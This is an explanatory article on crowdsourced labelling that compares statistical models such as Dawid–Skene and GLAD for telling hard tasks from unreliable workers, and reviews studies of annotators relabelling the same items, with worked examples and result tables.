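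The two sides often have different tasks in mind. Truth inference is most persuasive on matters of fact, such as whether two photos show the same athlete, while Plank draws many of her examples from language, where meaning depends on the reader. If better evidence or more careful thought could show that the minority was wrong, the minority votes are errors and v is a lower limit on the error rate. Otherwise, v measures how divided people are, and a high value does not indicate difficulty. Many tasks can produce both kinds of disagreement. When workers choose between two chatbot answers, for example, one may have missed a factual error and another may simply prefer a shorter reply.

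## How do statistical models separate a hard task from an unreliable worker?

A wrong vote may result from a hard task or an unreliable worker, and the vote alone doesn't show which. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly by studying how the same workers vote on many tasks. A worker who keeps disagreeing with everyone else is probably unreliable, and a task on which reliable workers disagree is probably hard.

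### Why one task is not enough

Suppose a requester asks whether a photo shows a dog or a deer, and draws workers at random from a large pool. In one pool, every worker is right 70% of the time. In another, half the workers are right 90% of the time and the other half guess. The chance that a worker from the second pool is right is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

which is the same as in the first pool. Any given split of the votes is therefore exactly as likely in one pool as in the other. Even a thousand votes on the photo would not show which pool the workers came from, because the votes would divide about 70–30 in both.

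The pools look different once the same workers have voted on many photos. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong. In the first pool, every pair agrees 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. In the second, two careful workers agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, while any pair that includes a guesser agrees half the time. After 100 shared photos, chance typically shifts these figures by about five percentage points, so the careful workers are easy to pick out.

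A third possibility is that the workers are equally reliable but some photos are harder than others. Everyone might be right 90% of the time on half the photos and have to guess on the rest.

| What varies | How often two workers agree | How votes divide |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: everyone is right 70% of the time | 58% for every pair | About 70–30 on every photo |
| Workers: half are right 90% of the time, half guess | 82% for two careful workers, 50% for other pairs | About 70–30 on every photo |
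| Photos: half are easy, half are guesswork | 66% for every pair | About 90–10 on easy photos, 50–50 on hard ones |

Average agreement across all pairs of workers is 58% in each of the first two cases. Vote counts alone therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, so requesters who want to judge their workers need to record who cast each vote.

### Estimating answers and workers together

A requester needs the right answers to measure a worker's reliability, but finding those answers is easier when the requester knows which workers are reliable. Most truth inference methods start by guessing the answers, then use them to score the workers, use the scores to improve the answers, and repeat until little changes.

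Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with three workers who judge whether pairs of product names refer to the same product. The second worker skipped the first pair.

| Pair | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different | – | Same | Same |
| 2 | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| 3 | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| 4 | Different | Same | Different | Different |
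| 5 | Different | Same | Different | Different |
| 6 | Different | Different | Same | Same |

Majority vote ties on pair 1 and gets pair 6 wrong. If the tie goes to "same", the three workers disagree with the majority answers three times, twice and once. A method called PM turns these counts into weights of 0, 0.41 and 1.10. In the next round, worker 3 outweighs the other two on pair 6, and all six answers are correct.

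The example also shows how fragile such methods are with little data. If the tie on pair 1 had been broken in favour of "different", each worker would have had two mistakes, so PM would have given worker 3 no more weight than the others. Pair 6 would then have stayed wrong or undecided.

### Dawid and Skene's model

The best-known method of this kind comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate how often each observer makes errors in patients' records when nobody knows the true answer. Their data came from anaesthetists who had rated the health of 45 patients on a four-point scale before surgery.

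Their model describes each worker by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each answer for each possible truth. One worker's matrix might look like this:

| Truth | Votes "dog" | Votes "deer" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 90% | 10% |
| Deer | 40% | 60% |

This worker often mistakes deer for dogs but rarely does the reverse. A "deer" vote from them is therefore strong evidence, since it is six times as likely if the animal is a deer than if it is a dog. A "dog" vote is only 2.25 times as likely if the animal is a dog than if it is a deer.

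Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2024), in *Peerannot*, a paper on a software library of that name for crowdsourced labels, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Take the majority answers as a first estimate of the truth.
2. Treat these estimates as correct, and calculate each worker's confusion matrix and how common each answer is.
3. Use the matrices to calculate the probability of each possible answer to each task.
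4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 uses Bayes' formula. The probability that the true answer is k is proportional to

π_k × θ_1(k) × θ_2(k) × … × θ_N(k)

where π_k is how common answer k is in the dataset, and θ_j(k) is the chance that worker j would have voted as they did if k were the truth. The results for all the possible answers are then scaled to add up to 1. From the second round on, step 2 uses these probabilities, so a task that is 80% likely to show a deer counts as 0.8 of a deer and 0.2 of a dog. Statisticians call this alternation the EM algorithm, for expectation–maximisation. Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure".

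Suppose two workers who are right 60% of the time vote "dog", and one who is right 95% of the time votes "deer". If both animals are equally common, the calculation is

deer: 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152

dog: 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The probability of "deer" is 0.152/(0.152 + 0.018), or about 0.89. The answer is fairly certain even though the vote is divided, with a variation ratio of 1/3, as in Joglekar and colleagues' 3–2 example. Eight of the weaker workers would all have to vote "dog" to outweigh the stronger one.

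ZenCrowd simplifies the model by giving each worker a single probability of being right, whatever the true label is. This leaves much less to estimate, but it cannot represent workers who err more often on one true label than another, like those in the table above. This pattern was common in one dataset that Zheng and colleagues examined, in which workers compared products. Workers were good at recognising when two products differed but poor at recognising when they were the same, because one visible difference is enough to rule out a match, while confirming a match requires checking every feature.

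Only about an eighth of the pairs referred to the same product, so Zheng and colleagues used the F1-score. It combines the share of real matches a method finds with the share of its claimed matches that are real. Dawid–Skene scored 71.6%, compared with 63.6% for ZenCrowd and 59.1% for majority vote.

A confusion matrix makes sense only if the options mean the same thing in every task. *HITSnDIFFs* (2024) points out that the model does not suit multiple-choice exams, where every question is different. In NetEaseCrowd, many of the options were positions in a set of three pictures, which may partly explain why ZenCrowd did slightly better than Dawid–Skene there.

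The model also treats all tasks with the same true answer as equally hard. If they were, their votes would split in similar ways, as in the first two cases of the dog-and-deer example. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) tested this assumption on labels from Mechanical Turk and on ratings of tooth decay. In both datasets, Dawid–Skene predicted too many tasks with middling vote counts. Versions that gave each task its own difficulty fitted the data more closely, although one that also allowed for guessing predicted too few middling counts on the Mechanical Turk data.

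### Adding difficulty

The best-known model with a difficulty for each task is GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues introduced it in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009) for tasks with two options. The probability that worker i labels task j correctly is

1/(1 + exp(−α_i β_j))

where α is the worker's ability and β is the easiness of the task, which is always positive. For example, a strong worker might have α = 2 and a weak one α = 0.5, while an easy task might have β = 2 and a hard one β = 0.25.

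| Probability of a correct vote | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong worker | 98% | 62% |
| Weak worker | 73% | 53% |

The strong worker is 21 times as likely to make a mistake on the hard task as on the easy one, but the weak worker is only 1.7 times as likely, so the weak worker's mistake is little evidence of the task's difficulty. GLAD therefore separates difficulty from unreliability by lowering a task's estimated easiness mainly when workers who do well elsewhere get it wrong, and lowering a worker's estimated ability mainly for mistakes on tasks that others find easy.

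An ability of 0 means that the worker's votes carry no information. A negative ability means that the worker is usually wrong, through malice or a consistent misunderstanding, such as confusing the two buttons. GLAD counts these votes in reverse, so they still help to identify the correct label.

The idea comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, uses the difference between ability and difficulty:

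probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

*Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) explains that a student whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. GLAD must estimate the correct answers as well as worker ability and task difficulty, because it has no answer key like the one an examiner uses.

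*Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) also uses the difference between skill and difficulty, and assumes that workers guess when a task is too hard for them. In simulations where both skill and difficulty varied widely, its model made fewer errors than choosing the most popular answer. The model averaged 2.6 wrong answers against 5.9 with the least varied tasks, and 19.9 against 23.4 with the most varied. The simulated workers followed the model's assumptions, so these results show how well it can work under ideal conditions.

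GLAD cannot represent a trick question. As a task gets harder, the chance that a worker with positive ability votes correctly falls towards 50% but never below it. If nine of ten workers say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, GLAD will normally rate the question as easy and infer that the answer is Sydney.

### How difficulty can change the answer

In GLAD, the weight of a vote is α × β, and all votes on a task share the same β. A harder task therefore reduces every vote's weight by the same factor. If a task has two options that are equally likely beforehand, this makes the model less confident but can't change which answer wins. Difficulty affects the winner only indirectly, by changing the estimates of the workers' abilities.

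That indirect effect can be large. Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 workers labelling 1,000 images. All workers were always right on the easy half. On the hard half, good workers were right 95% of the time and bad workers 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good workers to bad as 25 to 1, but it must be reversed, because majority vote would have made almost no errors if almost all the workers were good.

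Dawid–Skene did worse because it estimated each worker's accuracy from all their votes together, and the easy images made everyone look competent. On the easy and hard images combined, good workers were right 97.5% of the time and bad workers 77%, which would give a good worker's vote about three times the weight of a bad worker's. On the hard images, the only ones where the choice of method mattered, a good worker's vote should have had about 18 times the weight.

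Whitehill and colleagues also tested GLAD on real votes from Mechanical Turk. Workers judged whether each of 160 smiles was a Duchenne smile, which involves the muscles around the eyes and is associated with real enjoyment. GLAD matched two certified experts on 125 of the images, while majority vote matched them on 115. Answering "not Duchenne" every time would have matched them on 102. GLAD also beat majority vote at telling "male" from "female" Greebles, computer-generated figures whose correct labels the researchers knew. However, neither test compared GLAD with a method that models workers but not difficulty, so the gains may have come entirely from weighting the workers.

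### Does modelling difficulty improve accuracy?

Lefort and colleagues compared the methods on three simulated datasets with five options and ten votes per task. In the first, each worker had their own pattern of mistakes. In the second, each of 24 "students" shared the pattern of one of six "teachers". In the third, everyone was right on the easy half of the tasks but made mistakes on the hard half. The last column of the table is for a version of Dawid–Skene that sorts workers into five groups and estimates one confusion matrix per group.

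| Simulated data | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | Dawid–Skene, five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate patterns of mistakes | 77.5% | 89.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Shared patterns of mistakes | 71.0% | 75.5% | 64.5% | 79.5% |
| Easy and hard tasks | 81.0% | 81.0% | 84.5% | 66.0% |

In each row, the method whose assumptions match how the researchers generated the data does best. GLAD did worse than majority vote in the second row, partly because it gives each worker only one ability score and assumes that wrong votes spread evenly over the wrong options. A requester with real votes doesn't know which row applies, so Lefort and colleagues advise trying several methods.

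Tests on real data give less support for modelling difficulty. Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods and concluded that doing so did not significantly improve accuracy. The table shows the results for four of the methods on the four datasets where workers did not have to give a number.

| Method | Same product? | Positive tweet? | Relevant document? | Adult website? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89.7% | 93.3% | 54.2% | 36.0% |
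| ZenCrowd | 92.8% | 95.1% | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GLAD | 92.2% | 95.2% | 53.6% | 36.5% |
| Dawid–Skene | 93.7% | 96.0% | 61.3% | 36.1% |

Dawid–Skene was more accurate than GLAD on three of the four datasets, in one case by nearly eight percentage points, so modelling each worker's confusion matrix seems to have helped more than modelling task difficulty. ZenCrowd is a fairer comparison for GLAD because both give each worker a single score, and GLAD mainly differs by adding task difficulty. GLAD was 5.4 points more accurate than ZenCrowd on the documents and 1.1 points more accurate on the websites, but slightly less accurate on the products. On the documents, however, ZenCrowd was less accurate than majority vote, and GLAD closed most but not all of that gap.

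The large gap on the documents may also reflect the methods' initial estimates. When Zheng and colleagues started ZenCrowd with estimates of the workers' reliability from a simulated entrance test, its accuracy on the documents rose from 48.2% to 55.2%, while GLAD's barely changed. Methods that alternate between estimating the answers and estimating the workers' reliability can settle on a poor solution if their initial estimates are bad.

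GLAD was also slow in this comparison, taking more than an hour and a half on the 20,232 documents, while Dawid–Skene took 11 seconds. Its speed depends heavily on the software, since Whitehill and colleagues had used it to process a million images in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

*CROWDLAB* (2022) is more favourable to Dawid–Skene and GLAD, noting that practitioners often use both and that both perform strongly in benchmarks. This does not contradict Zheng and colleagues, because a method can perform well for reasons other than its difficulty estimates. The choice of method hardly matters when workers agree on most tasks. In a project where volunteers compared bird recordings, Lefort and colleagues found that majority vote matched self-declared experts on 95.4% of tasks, GLAD on 95.0% and Dawid–Skene on 94.6%.

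### Looking at the task itself

Dawid–Skene, ZenCrowd and GLAD use only the workers' votes and ignore the pictures being labelled. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2022) describes a score called WAUM that also uses the pictures. WAUM is now part of the peerannot library.

WAUM, the weighted area under the margin, uses a neural network trained to classify the pictures, with the workers' votes as labels. After each pass through the data, the margin for a vote is the probability the network gives to the worker's answer minus the second-highest probability it gives to any answer. The average of this margin over the whole of training is the vote's "area under the margin", and a picture's WAUM is the weighted average of these areas over all its votes. Votes count for more if they come from workers with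 good confusion matrices, especially for the categories to which the network gives high probability. A low WAUM means that the picture's labels were hard for the network to learn.

Suppose the workers who gave a photo six votes for dog, three for deer and one for horse are equally trustworthy. If the photo looks like a typical dog, the network might give probabilities of 90% to dog, 8% to deer and 2% to horse throughout training. The margins are then 0.82 for each dog vote, 0 for each deer vote and −0.06 for the horse vote, so WAUM is 0.49. If the photo is blurred and the network gives 60%, 30% and 10%, WAUM is only 0.16. The variation ratio is 0.4 in both cases, but the higher WAUM suggests that the disagreement came from worker error, and the lower one suggests that the photo was hard to label.

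This is most useful when there are few votes. LabelMe has at most three votes per picture, so entropy can take only four values. The network can still learn from similar pictures that other people labelled. On CIFAR-10H, where votes are plentiful, WAUM and entropy rank the pictures similarly overall but often differ on which are hardest.

Lefort and colleagues used the score to remove the worst pictures before training a new classifier. On CIFAR-10H, removing 1% of the pictures raised accuracy on new pictures from 72.5% to 72.7%, which is within the normal variation between training runs. The clearest gain was on LabelMe, where they combined WAUM with CoNAL, a network that learns the workers' confusions as it trains, including any they all share. Accuracy rose from 88.1% for the better of two CoNAL versions to 90.0%. On a collection of music clips, the best result rose only from 64.2% to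 64.5%. In a small simulation, removing a tenth of the tasks helped slightly, but removing a quarter lowered accuracy from 81% to 69%.

WAUM depends on the network, which may do poorly on a picture that people find easy. A low score also does not distinguish a hard task from an ambiguous one. Many of the lowest-scoring LabelMe pictures are city scenes with overlapping labels, like the one described earlier.

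### When the estimates are unreliable

In GLAD, the same votes are consistent with many scales of ability and difficulty. If every worker's α doubles and every task's β halves, each product αβ stays the same, and so do the predicted votes. GLAD sets the scale with priors that favour values within a certain range. A task with a β of 0.25 is therefore harder than one with a β of 2 in the same dataset, but β values are not comparable between datasets. The same problem arises within a dataset if one group of workers labels one set of tasks and another group, with no members in common, labels the rest. More divided votes on the second set could then mean either that its tasks are harder or that its workers are less able.

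Lefort and colleagues found that GLAD's accuracy on real data could change considerably with its priors. But priors also keep a handful of votes from having too much influence on the model's estimates. Among the bird recordings, the tasks with the highest entropy had two votes, one each way. GLAD's hardest tasks included one with 53 votes, split 29–24, and another with 43 votes, split 23–20. These splits have slightly lower variation ratios than a 1–1 tie but are much better evidence of difficulty.

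Estimates for workers can be just as uncertain, because most people in a typical dataset label only a few tasks. Confusion matrices are especially hard to estimate. With LabelMe's eight categories, each worker's matrix has 56 separate numbers, but the 59 active workers averaged at most 51 votes each. Dawid–Skene's results on this dataset have varied accordingly. A classifier trained on its labels correctly classified 86.8% of new pictures in Lefort and colleagues' 2022 paper but 81.1% in their 2024 paper, while the figure for majority vote hardly changed. Differences in training could also have contributed.

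*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) points out that the EM algorithm often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If a worker has labelled three deer, all correctly, their estimated chance of missing a deer is zero. When that worker next votes "dog", the formula multiplies the probability of "deer" by zero, so no number of votes from other people can make "deer" the answer.

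Their software avoids this by adding the equivalent of eight imaginary votes for each true answer, 60% of them correct. Three correct votes out of three then give an estimate of about 71%, and 100 out of 100 give 97%. Another remedy is to pool information across workers, so that the model assumes a new worker is similar to the average one until there is enough evidence otherwise. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that letting difficulty vary between tasks may be more realistic but adds quantities to estimate.

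### Shared mistakes and more than one right answer

All these models assume that workers make their mistakes independently. Suppose five workers are each right 80% of the time, and all five give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The answer is 99.9% certain if they worked independently but only 80% certain if four of them copied the first, and the votes look identical in both cases. Copying also makes workers seem more reliable than they are, because the models count agreement as evidence of reliability.

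In Lefort and colleagues' student–teacher simulation, students had the same tendencies as their teachers but still voted independently on each task. The paper calls this a test of correlated mistakes, but it does not test what happens when a misleading picture fools many people at once, which is harder to correct for. On the blurred deer photo, a model would probably accept "dog" and rate the workers who recognised the deer as less reliable.

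Shared mistakes may also be a problem when the annotators are AI models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene for combining labels from several language models that may each have their own systematic bias. But if the models learned from similar text and make the same mistake, Dawid–Skene will count each repetition as independent evidence.

The models can also go wrong when a task has more than one right answer. Suppose 60 workers judge tweets by one political standard and 40 by another, and the two standards give opposite answers for every tweet. Each tweet then has a variation ratio of 0.4. Starting from the majority answers, GLAD would estimate that the 60 are always right and the 40 always wrong. It would give the 40 negative abilities and so count their votes as evidence for the majority's answers. It would then rate the tweets as easy and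 the answers as almost certain.

The ability scores could still help the requester distinguish random clicking from consistent voting. Workers who click at random have abilities close to 0, because their votes are unrelated to anyone else's. Strongly negative scores mean that the 40 workers voted consistently, so the requester should ask them how they understood the question before discarding or reversing their votes.

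## What does asking the same workers again reveal?

Models based on votes alone estimate a dissenting worker's reliability from that person's votes on other tasks. A more direct check is to show the worker the same task again some weeks later. Someone who was guessing or undecided will often give a different answer the second time. If two workers disagree and each repeats their original answer, they probably hold different views.

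If 70% of a large crowd label a comment offensive, v is 0.3. As in the dog-and-deer example, the split alone does not show what kind of crowd it is, but asking everyone again would.

| Crowd | Two workers disagree | A worker contradicts their own earlier vote |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn and says "yes" 70% of the time | 42% | 42% |
| Half say "yes" 90% of the time, half toss a coin | 42% | 34% |
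| 70% always say "yes", 30% always say "no" | 42% | 0% |

If p is the chance that a particular worker says "yes", then

disagreement between workers = disagreement within workers + 2 × variance of p

The variance is zero if all workers lean the same way, and it grows as their settled views move apart. The formula assumes that workers forget their first vote and keep the same views between rounds. If so, workers on average agree with themselves at least as often as with one another.

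Asking workers the same question again does not show whether a consistent answer is correct. A worker who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer every time.

### Agreement with others and with oneself

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, propose reading the two kinds of agreement together.

| | Workers disagree with one another | Workers agree with one another |
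|---|---|---|
| Workers repeat their own answers | Different views | Straightforward task |
| Workers change their own answers | Ambiguous or hard task, or poor work | Systematic errors, or a change in values between rounds |

To test this, they chose 50 items from each of four language datasets, all ones on which earlier annotators had disagreed a lot. Workers judged whether posts were offensive, what sentiment a text expressed, whether one statement followed from another (entailment), and whether an expression referred to something (anaphora). Thirty people began the first task, and 16 completed all four tasks twice, two weeks apart. The last four columns of the table show the share of items in each cell of the grid.

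| Task | Agreement between workers | Agreement with own earlier vote | Different views | Straightforward | Ambiguous, hard or poor work | Systematic errors or changed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 18% | 38% | 30% | 14% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 10% | 38% | 46% | 6% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 20% | 28% | 48% | 4% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 10% | 56% | 22% | 12% |
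| All | 66.7% | 74.2% | 14.5% | 40% | 36.5% | 9% |

Workers contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time when asked again. The inconsistency was spread across workers, since even the most consistent repeated only 81.5% of their answers and the least consistent 67.5%. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary tasks, because the researchers had picked contentious ones.

Two different workers disagreed 33.3% of the time, and a worker disagreed with their own earlier vote 25.8% of the time. By the reasoning above, about three quarters of the disagreement came from workers who were unsure or inattentive, and the rest came from settled differences between workers. The share from settled differences was largest for entailment, at about a third. The researchers had instead expected offensive language and sentiment to be more subjective than the two linguistic tasks.

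They then tried to check the grid. Two postdoctoral researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and resolved disagreements through discussion with a third. These labels had no clear relationship with the two kinds of agreement (p = 0.26), and Abercrombie and colleagues say the experiment failed to validate their theory.

The test was also too weak to refute the theory. The two experts hardly agreed before their discussion, with a kappa of 0.47 for entailment and 0.02 for anaphora. Each item also had just 16 repeat votes, so chance would typically shift its self-agreement by about 11 percentage points, while the whole spread between items was only 16 points. Averages over a dataset vary much less by chance, so the grid is safer for comparing datasets than for diagnosing a single task.

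### Repeat labels on a large scale

In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) used repeated tweets to check their annotators, who labelled more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by the same person or by two different people.

The German and Spanish tweets both had low agreement between annotators, but for different reasons. German annotators gave a tweet the same label 81% of the time when they saw it again, but two different annotators matched only 50% of the time. Two people had labelled over 90% of the German tweets. Each was fairly self-consistent (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59 and 0.76), but alpha between annotators was only 0.34, so the two evidently read tweets differently.

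One person labelled over 95% of the Spanish tweets, and labelled about 40,000 of them twice. This annotator's self-agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.24. Annotators in most of the other languages scored above 0.6, so the difficulty of judging tweets is unlikely to be the main reason for the low score. Mozetič and colleagues concluded that the work on more than 250,000 Spanish tweets had largely been wasted. The variation ratio could not have revealed the problem, because nearly all of these tweets were labelled by only one person.

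The researchers recommend using self-agreement to find poor annotators and agreement between annotators to estimate how hard the task is. They add that agreement between annotators stops being a good guide to difficulty when alpha falls below about 0.4. As the German tweets show, low agreement can also come from two people applying different standards.

### Other reasons for changing an answer

Few researchers collect repeat votes. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how consistent individual annotators were. Most of those that gave enough detail repeated the items within a single session, when people may remember their earlier answers. Two papers compared different gaps between votes, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the gap grew.

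A longer gap reduces the influence of memory but gives people time to learn. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares each person's labels on the same texts before and after a long spell of annotation to study how their competence develops. A changed answer there may be an improvement.

Changes can also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Both readings went through nearly the same sequence of labels but started one step apart, so a simple count of changed labels would make the expert look erratic.

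Researchers can make a repeated item harder to recognise by changing how it looks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this by reversing the order of two AI responses, and ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

Another option is to measure each person's uncertainty when they first answer. Chen and Zhang (2023) did this in *Judgment Sieve* for ratings of toxic comments and of how similar two words are. They added context to items that individuals found unclear. When confident individuals disagreed on an item, they had people discuss it and write guidelines. Among the tenth of items with the most individual uncertainty, context reduced that uncertainty by 26% for comments and 21% for words. Among the tenth with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11% for comments and 22% for words. Adding context to every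 item increased disagreement by 2% to 4%, so people who understand a comment better may still judge it differently.

### Asking people to judge their own reasons

Asking a worker again can show that they changed their answer, but not whether the original answer was a mistake. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) addressed this by collecting reasons along with the votes. They took 500 entailment tasks from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per task. For each task, four annotators trained in computational linguistics marked a statement as true, false or neither, based on a short text. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, producing 1,933 label-reason pairs.

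At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons for each task, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason. If at least one of them did, they keep the label, however few people chose it. Tasks that keep two or more labels show human label variation.

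In one task, workers read that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", then judge the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Reason | Author's later verdict | Other annotators who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." | Rejected | 0 of 3 |
| Neither | The text gives only the lowest price | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
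| Neither | The text does not give a maximum price | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
| False | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected | 2 of 3 |

The variation ratio is 0.5, but only the label "neither" remains after the second round, so all the disagreement came from errors. Whether "false" counts as an error depends on whose opinion is used, because two other workers accepted the reason for it after the worker who gave that reason had dropped it.

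Across the 500 tasks, the annotators had chosen 878 labels, counting each label once per task. Of these, 129 (14.7%) were errors. The error rate was 25% for "false" and 20% for "true", but only 6% for "neither", perhaps because it is easy to argue that a text leaves something open. The paper also reports that 188 of the 500 tasks contained errors. This probably counts tasks on which someone rejected at least one of their own reasons, since 129 wrong labels could not be spread over 188 tasks.

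Removing the errors reduced the average number of labels per task from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Workers who had reconsidered their answers therefore still disagreed a good deal. These figures may not apply elsewhere, because every task came from a collection whose makers had selected tasks with close votes.

The dataset also shows how well vote counts identify errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious in several ways and checked the top 100.

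| Labels ranked by | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Chance | 15 |
| Fewest votes from ChaosNLI's 100 workers | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 42 |
| GPT-4's assessment of the reasons | 46 |
| Fewest acceptances by the other three annotators | 47 |

An unpopular label is two to three times as likely to be wrong as a label picked at random. But workers still defended most of the least popular labels a month or more later, so deleting those labels would remove more defensible answers than errors.

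The second round differed from the first because the annotators read one another's reasons, and some may have changed their minds because a colleague had a better argument. They also judged whether a reason made sense, which is easier than choosing the label again. Someone who misunderstood the instructions in both rounds would stand by the same mistake.

The method also takes a lot of annotators' time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which adds up to roughly 20 minutes of work per task. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models to write and check the reasons instead. The models wrote reasons for nearly every possible label, about three per task, and discarded many of them in a second pass. Removing the labels the models rejected improved a classifier more than removing those the annotators rejected. This approach cleans data with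 less human work, but a model rejecting its own reason is not direct evidence that a human voter would withdraw their vote.

### Two definitions of error

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr data with methods from survey research and psychological testing. They divide disagreement into four parts:

- **Task difficulty** makes a task confusing for everyone.
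- **Annotator tendency** is a lasting trait, such as carelessness or a habit of favouring one label.
- **Momentary noise** comes from passing states such as tiredness.
- **Alignment** is the extent to which particular annotators interpret tasks in the same way.

They first chose one consensus label for each task, the one whose reasons had received the most acceptances in total, and counted any other label as an error. They then repeated the analysis using the annotators' own later judgement as the standard, so a label was an error only if the person who gave it had since rejected their own reason for it.

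For each definition, a statistical model estimated how much the odds of an error varied between tasks and between people. The table gives these estimates as standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no variation.

| Source of variation | Error = differs from the consensus | Error = author later rejected the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Annotators | 0.30 | 1.19 |
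| "Trials" | 0.22 | Not estimated |

When errors were measured against the consensus, a typical annotator had an 18% chance of error on a typical task. The chance rose to 32% on a task one standard deviation harder, but only to 23% for an annotator one standard deviation worse than average, so the task mattered more than the annotator. When errors were measured against the annotators' own judgement, the typical chance was 7%. It rose to 21% for an annotator one standard deviation worse than average, but hardly changed from task to task.

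Both analyses use the same votes but define error differently. Suppose three people answer "neither", one answers "true", and all four later stand by their reasons. Under the consensus definition, the task has a 25% error rate, while a task with only one sensible answer might have no errors. The number of defensible answers varies between tasks, so the model shows large differences between tasks, which appear as differences in difficulty. When people's own judgement is the standard, the vote for "true" is not an error, and that source of variation disappears. The remaining variation comes from how often each person takes back an answer, which depends on how careful they were in the first round and how strict they were in the second.

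Ambiguity had opposite effects under the two definitions. It multiplied workers' odds of differing from the consensus by about 9, but lowered their odds of rejecting their own reason by 32%. Chew and colleagues suggest that people found their own answers to ambiguous tasks coherent even when others disagreed.

Both results are partly circular. The researchers called a task ambiguous if annotators had accepted reasons for more than one label. Such a task will nearly always contain labels that differ from the consensus, because only one label can be the consensus. An annotator who stands by a minority label also helps make the task count as ambiguous, while one who rejects it may leave only one accepted label. Features measurable without the votes, such as sentence length and the words shared by the text and the statement, predicted errors poorly under both definitions.

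In the study by Chew and colleagues, each annotator labelled each task only once. The two "trials" are two ways of scoring that one label, one of which also considers whether the annotator still accepted the reason. The figure for "trials" therefore does not measure momentary noise, although Chew and colleagues present it that way. To measure the effects of tiredness or distraction, researchers would need the same people to label the same tasks again.

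The estimates for annotators are also uncertain because there were only four annotators. One unusually careless or self-critical person could account for much of the 1.19. The near-zero figure for tasks is imprecise too, because real differences between tasks would be hard to detect with about four labels per task and few rejected reasons.

### One truth or many?

Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether a labelling job has one correct answer per task or several. It uses all the second-round verdicts, including those on other people's reasons, and measures how much acceptance depended on the task, who wrote the reason, who judged it, and the pairing of writer and judge. Acceptance should vary mostly between tasks if each has one correct answer, and more between individuals and pairings if the correct answer differs from person to person.

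The standard deviations were 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for tasks, 0.48 for pairings and 0.13 for authors. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better, and that keeping the full range of labels would be wiser than reducing each task to a consensus.

The evidence is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Differences between tasks were nearly as large as those between judges, and a judge can differ from others just by being strict. A typical judge accepted a typical reason about 91% of the time, while one who was a standard deviation stricter accepted it 76% of the time. A judge who rejects more reasons for every label may still agree with the others about what the text implies.

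The pairings are better evidence of different views, because they show whether some people accept each other's reasons more than their general strictness would predict. However, in four of the 16 pairings annotators judged their own reasons, so part of the effect may come from people preferring their own arguments.

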